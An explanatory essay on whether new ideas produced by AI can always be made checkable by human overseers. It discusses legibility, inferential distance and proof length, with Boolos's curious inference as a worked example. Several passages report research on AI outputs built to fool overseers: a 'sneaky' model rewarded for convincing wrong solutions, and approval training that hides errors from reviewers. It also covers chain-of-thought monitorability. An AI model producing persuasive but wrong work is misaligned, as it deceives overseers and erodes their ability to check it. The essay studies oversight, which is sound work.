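# Whether genuine conceptual advances by AI can always be made legible to human overseers

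## What it means for an idea to be legible, and the argument that every idea can be

In writing about artificial intelligence, a piece of machine-made work is legible if a person can follow it and check it. Legibility matters more now because AI systems produce research that the people judging it could not have produced themselves. Some fields have fairly mechanical ways to judge such work. A drug goes through trials, and a proof checker (a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows) accepts or rejects a proof. Philosophy and large parts of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have no comparable tests.

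Suppose an AI system offers a new framework in one of these fields. According to the framework, philosophers have been treating two different things as one, an old question makes no sense as posed, and a better question has a definite answer. There is no experiment or answer key to check this against, but the overseer, who may be one person or a team with tools, still has to either accept the framework and act on it or reject it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls work like this "conceptual research". People can evaluate it only by "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way than it does in the sciences.

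A small version of this is under way in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which required entrants to submit an original, mostly AI-generated essay on any philosophical topic and a report on how they produced it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and a committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves has until the end of January to judge them. The stakes are low, because a mistake would only mean awarding $3,000 to the wrong entrant.

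*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches a scenario late in the automation of research in which AI agents invent new research paradigms and new measures of safety. The agents also assemble more and more of the evidence on whether the next AI system is safe to deploy, and their concepts drift away from familiar ones. The human researchers become something like a funding body reading the results of a grant. A misjudgement at that point could put a dangerous system into use.

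Can an AI system, or anyone else, always explain such an idea well enough for human overseers to check it? The answer depends a good deal on what "explain" and "always" mean.

### Legible, verified, interpretable, persuasive

An idea is legible to overseers when they can follow the case for it and judge for themselves whether that case holds. Researchers disagree about whether legibility requires both abilities or only the first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) counts an explanation as legible only if its audience can understand it well enough to spot any error. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, from 0 to 4 only on whether the user can read and follow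 it, so a confused or mistaken chain can still earn a 4. All five models scored this way averaged above 97% of the maximum. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that developers were still using different working definitions of legibility in November 2026.

The weaker sense of legibility suits the purpose of Emmons and colleagues, who wanted a model's reasoning to stay readable enough for a monitor to notice when it turns toward something harmful. It doesn't suit an overseer deciding whether to accept a new framework, because clear prose that keeps the reader from noticing a mistake would still get full marks. That decision requires legibility in the stronger sense, and near-perfect scores on the weaker one are little evidence of it.

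Legible work can be wrong. A well-known "proof" that 1 equals 2 sets *a* equal to *b* and later divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A pupil who knows some algebra can follow every line and find the bad one, so the argument is legible to that pupil even though its conclusion is false and no careful reader believes it. If a model wrote the proof, reading it would also teach the pupil nothing about how the model works.

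A finding is verified when somebody has shown it to be correct by methods the field accepts. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish verified findings from understood ones. One of their examples is lithium, which works in trials although nobody can fully explain how. Mathematics has purer cases, because a proof checker can verify a proof that no human understands. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, links to a Smithsonian report of a 17-million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Nobody comes to believe a theorem by reading a proof that long. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the question of whether people will commonly be able to verify AI discoveries before they can understand them.

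A model is interpretable to the extent that researchers understand its inner workings. Suppose they trace why an image model labelled a mole cancerous and find that it responded to a ruler beside the mole in the photograph. The mole may still be cancerous, but knowing how the model reached its diagnosis gives them no new reason to believe it. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI-made science, distinguishes interpretability from legibility. Carter worries about whether people will understand what the models produce, however much they can see inside them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes the danger of a theory that predicts accurately but that scientists cannot argue about or extend, and whose point of failure they cannot foresee.

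Work can persuade its readers even when it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles, and in the "sneaky" role they rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced a smaller model acting as judge. As training went on, people checking the sneaky solutions under time limits became less accurate. Someone fooled in this way presumably feels that they have followed the argument, so the feeling is poor evidence of legibility. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a tougher test, which is whether scientists taught by the AI can then solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. This test shows whether they have understood the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the idea is true, since generations of Ptolemaic astronomers used a wrong framework competently.

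### Legible to whom, how fast, and with what

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out that an explanation that satisfies an expert may be impenetrable to a layperson. Experts also differ among themselves, and what suits a mathematician may not suit an experimental biologist. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests a more exact approach, which measures how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and known results. If writer and reader both have the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra), the proof can use the word without defining it. If the reader lacks the concept, the proof has to include the definition and whatever the definition rests on. The same argument might therefore be a page long for one reader and a book for another. Letovsky allows that size may not be the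 only criterion, but it does explain why an idea can be judged legible only relative to a particular reader.

Whether an idea is legible also depends on how much time the reader has. Kirchner and colleagues measured how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit, and they noted that this is only one of many ways to measure legibility. Limited time also affects which ideas people read at all. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose argument Daily Nous presented in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), observes that readers with limited time and expertise need evidence about the evidence, such as who wrote a paper and which journal accepted it. A reader who commented on the piece described the effect of lacking that evidence. This reader had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author made sense and would be worth the effort, but could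 not assume the same of a hard passage from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Legibility also depends on the overseer's tools. The scale that Emmons and colleagues used measures whether the user can follow along "without external aid", but a real overseer has colleagues, notes, proof checkers and other AI systems to help. Carlsmith suspects that such help has limits, and thinks it would be hard to get average crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory, however much AI assistance they had. Carter calls legibility a matter of degree, but it may be clearer to say that an idea is legible to a particular overseer, within a given time, using particular tools.

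### Three readings of "always"

Filling in those places differently turns the claim that people can always make an advance legible into three separate claims.

| Reading | Who can check the idea | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | any competent person | hours or days |
| Trained | experts who study for the purpose | years |
| Eventual | someone, perhaps in a later generation | no limit |

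Under the trained reading, no single expert has to understand the whole case. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something none of its members fully grasps, as long as the understanding is spread across its human members and the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

If the quick reading is true, so are the other two, but the truth of a weaker reading doesn't establish a stronger one. A single idea that no human could ever check would refute all three. The physicist David Deutsch defends something close to the eventual reading. The discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* summarises his view as the claim that human beings can explain anything that anyone can explain, and in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that humans and artificial general intelligence "have the same range". Even if he is right, his view gives very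 little help to an overseer who has to decide by the end of the month.

The opposing claims also depend on which reading is meant. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. The second claim is almost certainly correct on the quick reading, since most competent people could not check even a human's new paper in algebraic geometry within days. On the eventual reading, it is a bold thesis about the limits of the human mind. The trained reading matters most for oversight, because an institution can pay for years of study but cannot wait for a later generation.

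### What counts as a conceptual advance

A conceptual advance is a new concept, distinction or framework that makes it possible to ask new questions or answer ones that were previously unanswerable. A brilliant chess move is not a conceptual advance, even if it looks baffling. Carter notes that even the strongest chess engine cannot change how the pieces move, but a powerful scientific intelligence could change the core concepts people use to describe the world.

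Natural selection is the familiar example. Naturalists before Darwin and Wallace could describe how well a woodpecker's beak suited its work, but they had no good explanation of how the fit arose without a designer. Natural selection explained it using ordinary facts. Offspring vary, they inherit much of the variation from their parents, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Biologists came to see species as changing populations rather than fixed creations. They could also ask questions that would have made little sense earlier, such as what a peacock gains from a tail that makes it easier to catch.

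The limit in calculus is a more technical case. To find the slope of the curve *y* = *x*² at a point, early users of calculus took a small step *h* and computed

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²) / *h* = 2*x* + *h*,

then dropped the *h* to get 2*x*. The answer is right, but the reasoning is in trouble, because the division requires that *h* is not zero and the last step treats it as zero. Nineteenth-century mathematicians repaired this with a definition. A quantity that depends on *h* has the limit *L* as *h* approaches zero if, for every positive number ε, however small, there is a positive number δ such that the quantity lies within ε of *L* whenever *h* is within δ of zero without being zero. For the slope, 2*x* + *h* lies within ε of 2*x* whenever *h* is smaller than ε in size, so δ = ε does the job and *h* never has to vanish. With the definition in hand, mathematicians could state precisely, and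 settle, whether an unbroken curve can fail to have a slope at every single point. It can.

### The argument for "always"

The case for thinking that overseers can check any advance of this kind rests on four premises.

1. Every genuine conceptual advance has a finite case for it, meaning a body of reasons and evidence of limited length that shows it to be right.
2. Someone can put that case in terms that overseers have or can acquire.
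3. Overseers can get through the case with the time and memory they have.
4. Whoever gets through the case can tell a good case from a bad one.

If all four hold, every genuine advance is legible, meaning that it has an explanation overseers can follow and judge.

Premise 1 requires only that a case for the idea exist. The case need not retrace how the machine reached the idea, just as a textbook proof leaves out the mathematician's false starts. On Kirchner and colleagues' account, too, a legible solution is one that people can check for correctness, however the model reached it. Premise 3 is needed because a finite text can still be longer than anyone could read in a lifetime. Without premise 4, the argument would be about persuasion, because the other premises show only that people can read the case to the end and form an opinion.

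How much the argument depends on each premise varies with the reading of "always". On the quick reading, overseers have only hours, so premise 3 is very demanding and the words "or can acquire" add almost nothing to premise 2. On the eventual reading, they have no deadline and can use paper and computers in place of memory, so premise 3 is easier to satisfy and the argument depends more on premises 2 and 4.

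All four premises have critics. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that solutions to alignment may rest on heuristics that AI systems learn from patterns across vast amounts of data, and it is unclear whether such a heuristic has the kind of finite case behind it that premise 1 requires. Against premise 2, *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some AI discoveries will depend on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to one another but not to people. On premise 3, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) warns that human cognitive limits could become a serious obstacle to assessing what machines find. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives an example that bears on premises 2 and 3, in which a superintelligence has to decide whether some intricate interaction with a million bots counts as manipulation, and cannot explain the situation to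 a human at all. On premise 4, Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some research tasks, and that training AI systems on human approval concentrates the systems' errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

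## Inferential distance: how far an explanation has to reach

Premise 3 is that overseers can work through the case for a new idea with the time and memory they have. How much time and memory this takes depends on how much background they lack. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this gap inferential distance, meaning the number of steps or concepts one person still needs before another can explain a particular point to them. A biologist can explain the evidence for evolution fairly quickly to a physicist who has never encountered the theory, because the physicist already knows what counts as evidence and expects nature to be orderly. With a listener who has no scientific background, the biologist has to start with what evidence is and why some kinds are stronger than others, and probably won't reach the evidence for evolution itself in one short conversation.

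### Why explainers stop too early

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate these distances. When an explanation fails, the explainer has usually gone back one step but the listener needed two or more. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". That is a powerful argument to a physicist brought up on the history of science from Newton to Einstein. To someone else it is only mildly interesting, since simplicity doesn't seem much help with office politics or a broken car. The biologist then takes the listener for an idiot, and the listener thinks the biologist is arrogant for treating a weak argument as decisive.

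This also explains why a claim several steps away tends to sound absurd and not just unproven. A listener who expects to be one step from the speaker assumes that any good support for the claim would be visible, or at most one remark away. Seeing none, the listener concludes that there is none, and that only a liar or a fool would make the claim and expect people to believe it. The only flaw in this reasoning is the starting assumption. A listener who allowed that the support might be ten steps away would learn little from failing to see it. But as Yudkowsky notes, an explainer who points out the ten steps will probably sound condescending.

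Yudkowsky explains the expectation in evolutionary terms. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people without writing, so everyone had the same general knowledge. Somebody who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. In such a band, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was likely to be lying or foolish.

That story is conjecture. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people inherited such a habit, and the LessWrong definition attributes the evolutionary explanation only to "some people". An obvious difficulty is that every band had children, and adults must have spent years teaching them to track animals or make tools, starting from almost no background. But the claim that explainers misjudge their listeners doesn't depend on the story, and psychologists have tested a similar claim.

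### Tapping out a tune

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology graduate student at Stanford, ran an experiment described in *The Curse of Knowledge* (Heath and Heath, 2006). She assigned people to be "tappers" or "listeners". Each tapper chose a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and tapped its rhythm on a table, and a listener tried to name it. Before the listeners guessed, the tappers predicted that they would be right 50% of the time. The listeners named three of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

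The relevant finding is that tappers overestimated how often listeners would recognize the song by a factor of twenty. Heath and Heath's explanation is that tappers can't help hearing the tune in their heads as they tap, and so can't imagine what the taps are like without it. The listeners' low score doesn't show how often explanations fail, because tapping is a terrible way to convey a song. The listeners also presumably knew most of the songs already, so they weren't missing a concept.

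Ordinary speech produces a similar error. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly at the University of Chicago had speakers read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey one meaning. When speakers thought the listener had understood them, they were wrong nearly half the time, the University of Chicago Chronicle reported. Keysar and Henly chose the sentences for their ambiguity, so everyday talk presumably goes better than that. More surprisingly, people who overheard the speaker and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker was conveying it, according to the Chicago Maroon. This doesn't fit well with Heath and Heath's explanation, because the overhearers had the same knowledge as the speakers but weren't misled by it in the same way. It also suggests that overseers could take a simple precaution by having someone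 other than the explainer judge whether an explanation has worked.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments on a related effect, in which adults' own knowledge distorts their predictions about a person who holds a false belief. They found the effect again, but at less than half the size the original study reported. All of this evidence is also about people explaining things to people, and a language model might be better or worse than a tapper at guessing what its reader lacks.

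### A chain of forty steps

Small failures of understanding matter because they compound. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the case for a new framework has 40 steps, and an overseer has a 0.97 probability of grasping each one. If grasping one step makes no difference to the chance of grasping another, the probability of grasping all of them is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30.

So an overseer who does very well on each step still loses the argument somewhere about seven times in ten. Now suppose the explainer tests the overseer after every step, goes back over whatever went wrong, and so raises the probability for each step to 0.995. The result is

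0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82.

To achieve this, the testing has to catch and repair five out of every six misunderstandings. Success is less likely over longer chains. Yudkowsky speaks of scientific conclusions a hundred steps from common knowledge, and over a hundred steps the same two probabilities give overall chances of success of about 5% and 61%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. If all 40 rest on one concept that 3% of overseers lack, the same people will fail at every step and the other 97% will follow the whole argument. If each step instead loses a different 3%, nobody will be left after 34 steps. So with a probability of 0.97 per step, the share who follow everything could be anywhere from zero to 97%. At 0.995, at least 80% will follow everything, because 40 steps that each lose 0.5% of overseers can lose at most 20% in total. Testing at each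 step therefore helps even if the independence assumption is badly wrong.

The probability per step could also fall as the overseer tires or runs out of memory. If it dropped from 0.97 to 0.94 for the last 20 steps, the chance of understanding the whole chain would be about 16%.

The tests have to check understanding directly, for example by asking the overseer to apply the step to a new case. Asking "do you follow?" is not enough, because listeners misjudge their own understanding too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), native Italian speakers listened to Spanish and to Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and they overestimated their grasp of what the speaker meant more with Spanish. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. The closer language made listeners more confident, and that confidence was misplaced. If ideas work like languages in this respect, which is a guess, a new framework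 written in familiar words could be riskier than one full of strange symbols, because the overseer would be less likely to notice that they were lost.

### When missing background looks like a mistake

The pupil who caught the division by zero in the "proof" that 1 equals 2 may well object again when reading a sound proof that divides by *x*² + 1. This division is valid if *x* is a real number, because the square of a real number is never negative and so *x*² + 1 is never zero. But a pupil who doesn't know this about squares sees the same suspicious move in both proofs.

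Overseers judging a distant idea are in the pupil's position at many steps, so finding an apparent hole in the argument is weaker evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer starts out giving an argument a 50% chance of being sound. If the argument is close to what the overseer knows, perhaps 5% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones will seem to have a hole. Finding one then cuts the probability that the argument is sound to about 5%. If the argument is far from what the overseer knows, perhaps 90% of sound arguments and all unsound ones will seem to have a hole, and finding one lowers the probability only to about 47%.

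When overseers find an apparent gap in a new framework that nobody has checked, it is better to ask about it and check the answer than to assume the gap is due to their own ignorance. That assumption is sensible for a standard textbook, which many experts have already checked, but here it would protect bad arguments as well as good ones. If the explainer replies that squares of real numbers are never negative, and the overseer can confirm this separately, the gap closes. But if every answer opens two more gaps, the overseer still can't tell whether the argument is bad or just depends on many ideas they haven't learned yet.

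### A patient tutor and a busy student

An optimist could reply that each of these distances is finite, and that an explainer who goes back far enough will eventually reach something the listener accepts. Yudkowsky recommends building the explanation from there. Human experts do this badly, partly because they misjudge where to start and partly because it is tedious. An AI tutor could test each overseer to find the right starting point, tailor the explanation accordingly, and answer the same question as many times as needed.

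This seems right as a reply to the claim that distance alone makes an idea unlearnable. It doesn't establish premise 3, however, because even with a patient tutor the learner needs time. The economics paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) starts from the observation that people absorb information at a limited rate and don't live very long. Each generation of innovators has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. If the stock of knowledge grows, so does this "burden of knowledge", and people must study for longer or learn a narrower field.

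In Jones's model, a person who learns a field of breadth *b* when knowledge has depth *D* takes in an amount *b* × *D*, and the cost of education rises with that amount. If the amount of education is fixed, so is *b* × *D*, and doubling the depth therefore halves the breadth each person can master. A problem that spans several fields then needs about twice as many specialists.

Jones tested the model on patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first innovation, Jones's stand-in for time spent in education, rose by 0.6 years per decade. The average size of US teams grew by 17% per decade, and a measure of specialisation by 6%. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their great work rose by six years. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found no rise in productivity beyond early middle age to make up for the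 later start.

*Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports a more dramatic change among principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects. Close to 18% were 36 or younger in 1980, but only about 3% were by 2010. The paper describes specialisation as very likely one cause of the rising age at which scientists win funding. Funding policy could easily be another, so the inventors' ages are better evidence of a growing burden.

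These figures come from people who produce ideas, and checking an idea may take less training than inventing it. Many students can follow a proof that they could never have found. Even discovery doesn't always require long training. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with many first-time authors tend to produce more disruptive science, and suggests that beginners may benefit from having fewer assumptions to unlearn. This is a correlation, and the beginners may well have had experienced colleagues to catch their mistakes. Still, it suggests that long training has a drawback for overseers too, since they may become attached to the framework that a new idea would replace.

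New ideas can also reduce the burden. Jones's model leaves open whether the depth of knowledge rises or falls as technology improves, because a new idea may replace or simplify old ones. Archimedes needed an ingenious argument to find the area of a segment of a parabola, but a student who knows calculus can do it in a few lines. An AI system that produced such simplifications would shorten some distances while it lengthened others, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

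The difficulty is greater if many advances arrive at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist needs three months to check one advance and that an institute employs 40 specialists. The institute can check 160 advances a year. If AI systems produce 1,000 unrelated ones a year, it needs more staff, which is expensive but possible. If each advance builds on the one before, more staff won't solve the problem. A specialist must learn the previous nine advances before checking the tenth, and working through all ten takes two and a half years. If a new advance arrives every month, a specialist who starts immediately and works without a break will have checked four by the end of the year, while the AI systems will have produced twelve.

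Specialists could divide the chain of advances, each checking one and trusting colleagues for the rest. This is a form of the shared understanding that Heidari and Mohseni accept. But whoever checks the twelfth advance still has to know what the first eleven mean, so dividing the work saves time only to the extent that people can learn to use a concept faster than they can check the case for it.

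## Spelling out a new concept in old terms, and what it costs

New words usually come with definitions, so an AI system could replace the new words in a case with their definitions, replace any new words in those definitions, and continue until only familiar vocabulary remained. The case would get longer, but overseers could read it with the concepts they already have and save the considerable time it takes to learn new ones. This would be the easiest way to satisfy Premise 2, that someone can put the case in terms that overseers have or can acquire.

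### Defining a word and then removing it

A whole number is prime if it is greater than 1 and is not the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. This is an explicit definition, meaning it states in old vocabulary exactly when the new word applies. Replacing the word with its definition is then routine. For example, "There is no largest prime" becomes "for every whole number *m* greater than 1, there is a larger whole number that is not the product of two whole numbers greater than 1".

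The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two conditions that a definition of a new word in old terms traditionally has to meet. Eliminability means that every sentence containing the new word has an equivalent without it. Conservativeness means that the definition makes nothing new provable in the old vocabulary, so if someone uses the word "prime" to prove a fact about multiplication, a proof of that fact must also exist without the word. Logicians then call the enlarged system a conservative extension of the old one.

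Conservativeness rules out definitions that add claims of their own. Suppose somebody calls a number "grand" if it is greater than *y* and less than 10, without fixing *y*. Then 5 is both grand, taking *y* as 4, and not grand, taking *y* as 6. This is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Some words have no explicit definition. Someone who points at a branch and says "let the insect on that branch be called Charlie" may have added a name that nothing in the old language could replace. Many mathematical terms do have explicit definitions. Whitehead and Russell called the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* "typographical conveniences", but they also wrote, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, that a definition of cardinal number may "express a notable advance". Both remarks can be right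 if a new word changes what people can manage to think about without changing what is true.

Restating a sentence without one of its words can make it much longer. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, shows this by removing number words. "There are at least three books" becomes "for any two things, there is a book different from both". The same method turns "there are at least one million books in Cambridge University library" into a correct sentence of roughly ten million symbols, which would be about 10 km long in ordinary print. Nobody could learn from reading it how many books the library has.

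Definitions that build on one another make this worse. Suppose a framework has 40 new concepts, and each definition after the first uses the previous concept twice. The last concept, spelled out in full, would contain 2³⁹ copies of the first definition, or about 550 billion. An overseer reading one copy a second would need more than 17,000 years to finish.

### Proofs without lemmas

Removing concepts from an argument adds even more length, because arguments reuse results as well as words. A lemma is an intermediate result that someone proves once and can then use repeatedly. In formal logic, the cut rule allows this. If some assumptions prove *A*, and the same assumptions together with *A* prove *B*, then the assumptions alone prove *B*. *A* is the lemma, and it need not appear in the final statement.

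Gentzen showed in 1935 that the cut rule is dispensable. *Introduction to Proof Theory* (Girlando and Marin, 2023) presents a version of the result in which every theorem has a proof without cuts, and such a proof contains only formulas that are already parts of the theorem. The procedure for removing cuts is called cut elimination. It seems to be what a cautious overseer would want, since the finished proof uses no ideas from outside the statement it proves.

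Spelling out a new concept in old terms can make a proof enormously longer. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Statman and Orevkov with first showing how much longer, and gives a construction that shows why. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Without lemmas, proving that 65,536 has the property takes 65,536 steps, because the proof has to go up from 0 one number at a time.

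A lemma makes the proof much shorter. Call *x* "strong" if adding 2ˣ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. Then 0 is strong, because 2⁰ is 1 and adding 1 preserves the property. If *x* is strong, so is *x* + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. It takes 16 steps to show that 16 is strong. Since 0 has the property and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, it follows that 65,536 has the property too.

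Applying the trick to strength itself adds a second layer of lemmas, about jumps between strong numbers, which cuts the 16 steps to 4. As layers are added, the number a short proof can reach goes from 1 to 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. If the formulas are written carefully, the proof with lemmas grows only polynomially with the number of layers, whereas the length of a proof without them must be at least equal to the number it reaches.

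The mailing-list post *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022) reproduces an example from the logician Harvey Friedman, who considers a similar climb to a stack of eight 2s, each the exponent of the one below it. Friedman estimates that an ordinary proof would take about ten pages, and says that a proof without lemmas would not fit in the solar system. The post also quotes the philosopher George Boolos's complaint in *Don't eliminate cut* (1984) that nobody can carry on "sustained ordinary reasoning" in a system with no way to use earlier conclusions.

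Gödel had found a related way to shorten proofs in 1936. First-order logic can talk about all the individual things in a domain, such as the numbers. Second-order logic can also talk about all sets or properties of those things, third-order logic about sets of those sets, and so on. As Ketland states the result, infinitely many statements of arithmetic have a proof of some length *l* at one level but no proof as short as 2 to the power *l* at the level below. The result also holds if 2 to the power *l* is replaced by any other function of *l* that a computer could in principle calculate, however fast it grows.

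Moving up a level also makes new statements provable, but the shorter proofs don't always depend on stronger assumptions. Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of whole numbers, has a conservative second-order extension called ACA₀. Every statement of arithmetic that ACA₀ proves already has a proof in Peano arithmetic, but that proof may be vastly longer. So even when a vocabulary is removable in the logician's sense, the proofs without it can be too long to use in practice.

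### Boolos's curious inference

*A curious inference* (Boolos 1987) gives a vivid example, in which the premises and the conclusion are both in plain first-order terms. In the following version, "s" means "the next number after", so ssss1 is 5.

- A1. *f*(*n*, 1) = s1, for every *n*.
- A2. *f*(1, s*x*) = ss*f*(1, *x*), for every *x*.
- A3. *f*(s*n*, s*x*) = *f*(*n*, *f*(s*n*, *x*)), for every *n* and *x*.
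- A4. 1 has the property *D*.
- A5. If *x* has *D*, then s*x* has *D*, for every *x*.
- Conclusion: *f*(ssss1, ssss1) has *D*.

The first three premises define a function *f* that grows extraordinarily fast. The last two are that 1 has the property *D* and that if a number has *D*, so does the next. The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has *D*.

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
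| *f*(1, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *f*(2, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| *f*(3, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| *f*(4, *x*) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 2s |

The first row doubles *x*, the second raises 2 to the power *x*, and the third gives a stack of *x* 2s. A stack of only five 2s equals the number from the previous example, which has almost 20,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

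The obvious first-order proof starts from 1 and applies A5 repeatedly until it reaches *f*(5, 5). *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports Boolos's proof that, in a standard textbook system, any first-order derivation of the conclusion, however clever, has at least *f*(4, 4) symbols. This bound holds even though the system is one of natural deduction, which allows results to be reused as lemmas. Boolos concluded that it is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device to write the derivation down.

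The second-order proof is short and introduces one new notion. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and contains s*x* whenever it contains *x*. *N* is the set of things that belong to every inductive set.

1. *N* is itself inductive. The number 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if *x* belongs to every inductive set, so does s*x*.
2. By A4 and A5, the things that have *D* form an inductive set. Everything in *N* therefore has *D*.
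3. Call *n* "good" if *f*(*n*, *x*) is in *N* for every *x* in *N*. To see that 1 is good, consider the set of all *x* for which *f*(1, *x*) is in *N*. It contains 1, because *f*(1, 1) is s1. If it contains *x*, it contains s*x*, because A2 gets from *f*(1, *x*) to *f*(1, s*x*) by moving up two places. So this set is inductive, and everything in *N* belongs to it.
4. If *n* is good, then s*n* is good. Consider the set of all *x* for which *f*(s*n*, *x*) is in *N*. It contains 1, by A1. If *f*(s*n*, *x*) is in *N*, then *f*(*n*, *f*(s*n*, *x*)) is in *N* too, because *n* is good, and by A3 that is the same thing as *f*(s*n*, s*x*). So this set is also inductive and takes in all of *N*.
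5. By steps 3 and 4, the good numbers form an inductive set, so everything in *N* is good. Since 5 is in *N*, so is *f*(5, 5), and by step 2 it has *D*.

The proof doesn't require working out how big *f*(5, 5) is. Ketland divides a version of it into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified them all quickly. Boolos's own version, with no abbreviations, fills less than a page.

Similar but much smaller gaps turn up in everyday reasoning. Anyone who can count sees at once that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation of this, with the numbers spelled out as described earlier, would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Boolos concluded from the curious inference that standard first-order logic can't be a good model of how people recognize that one thing follows from another.

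### Teaching the notion instead

The short proof is short because it quantifies over *every* inductive set. The word "inductive" has an explicit definition in terms of sets, and a writer could replace it everywhere without much trouble. But first-order logic cannot define *N*, so there is nothing to substitute for it. An overseer who insists on first-order terms is asking for a different proof, one that exists in principle but that nobody could write down.

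The argument that every advance is legible needs premises 2 and 3 to be true of the same version of the case. The first-order proof satisfies premise 2 because it uses only terms from the original problem, but it fails premise 3 on any reading of "always", since even unlimited generations of readers could not get through it. The second-order proof satisfies premise 3, and it also satisfies premise 2 once the overseer learns what an inductive set is, which takes a few minutes. So a hopelessly long paraphrase of a new idea doesn't show that the idea is illegible, because teaching the concept may take less work.

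Experiments with automated theorem provers also suggest that the hard part is finding the concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several higher-order logic provers, none of which could solve it without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one stating that *f*(*x*, *y*) belongs to every inductive set. With these, a prover called E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds and worked out the lemmas on its own. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E needed about 0.3 seconds.

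These provers do badly without the definition because their designers built them around cut elimination. Avoiding cuts makes the search more manageable but excludes some short proofs from it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) still describes a person supplying the definition by hand. This limitation is specific to this kind of prover and is weak evidence about language models, many of which were presumably trained on text about inductive sets.

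Boolos's example makes the case for teaching look stronger than it is, because his readers already understood talk of sets and had only one new notion to learn. An AI system's concept might depend on dozens of other unfamiliar concepts, and the example gives no upper limit on how long those would take to learn.

Overseers also have to decide whether to trust the new concept. The short proof assumes that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Ketland points out that nominalists, philosophers who deny that sets and numbers exist, can't accept this assumption and have no feasible proof of their own. An overseer would be in a similar position if a new framework brought new assumptions, because they couldn't check its shortcut against the full derivation. A general proof of conservativeness would help. It would show that the new vocabulary can't be used to prove anything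 in the old terms that wasn't already provable, so overseers could rely on its shortcuts without spelling them out. For a framework in philosophy or alignment research, it's hard to see what such a proof would look like.

### When there is no concept to teach

All this assumes that the machine has a concept to teach. The mathematician Asvin G. gives a reason to doubt that in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*. On this account, solving a problem is a search through possible moves, and a concept is anything that reshapes the search. A good concept replaces a great deal of computation.

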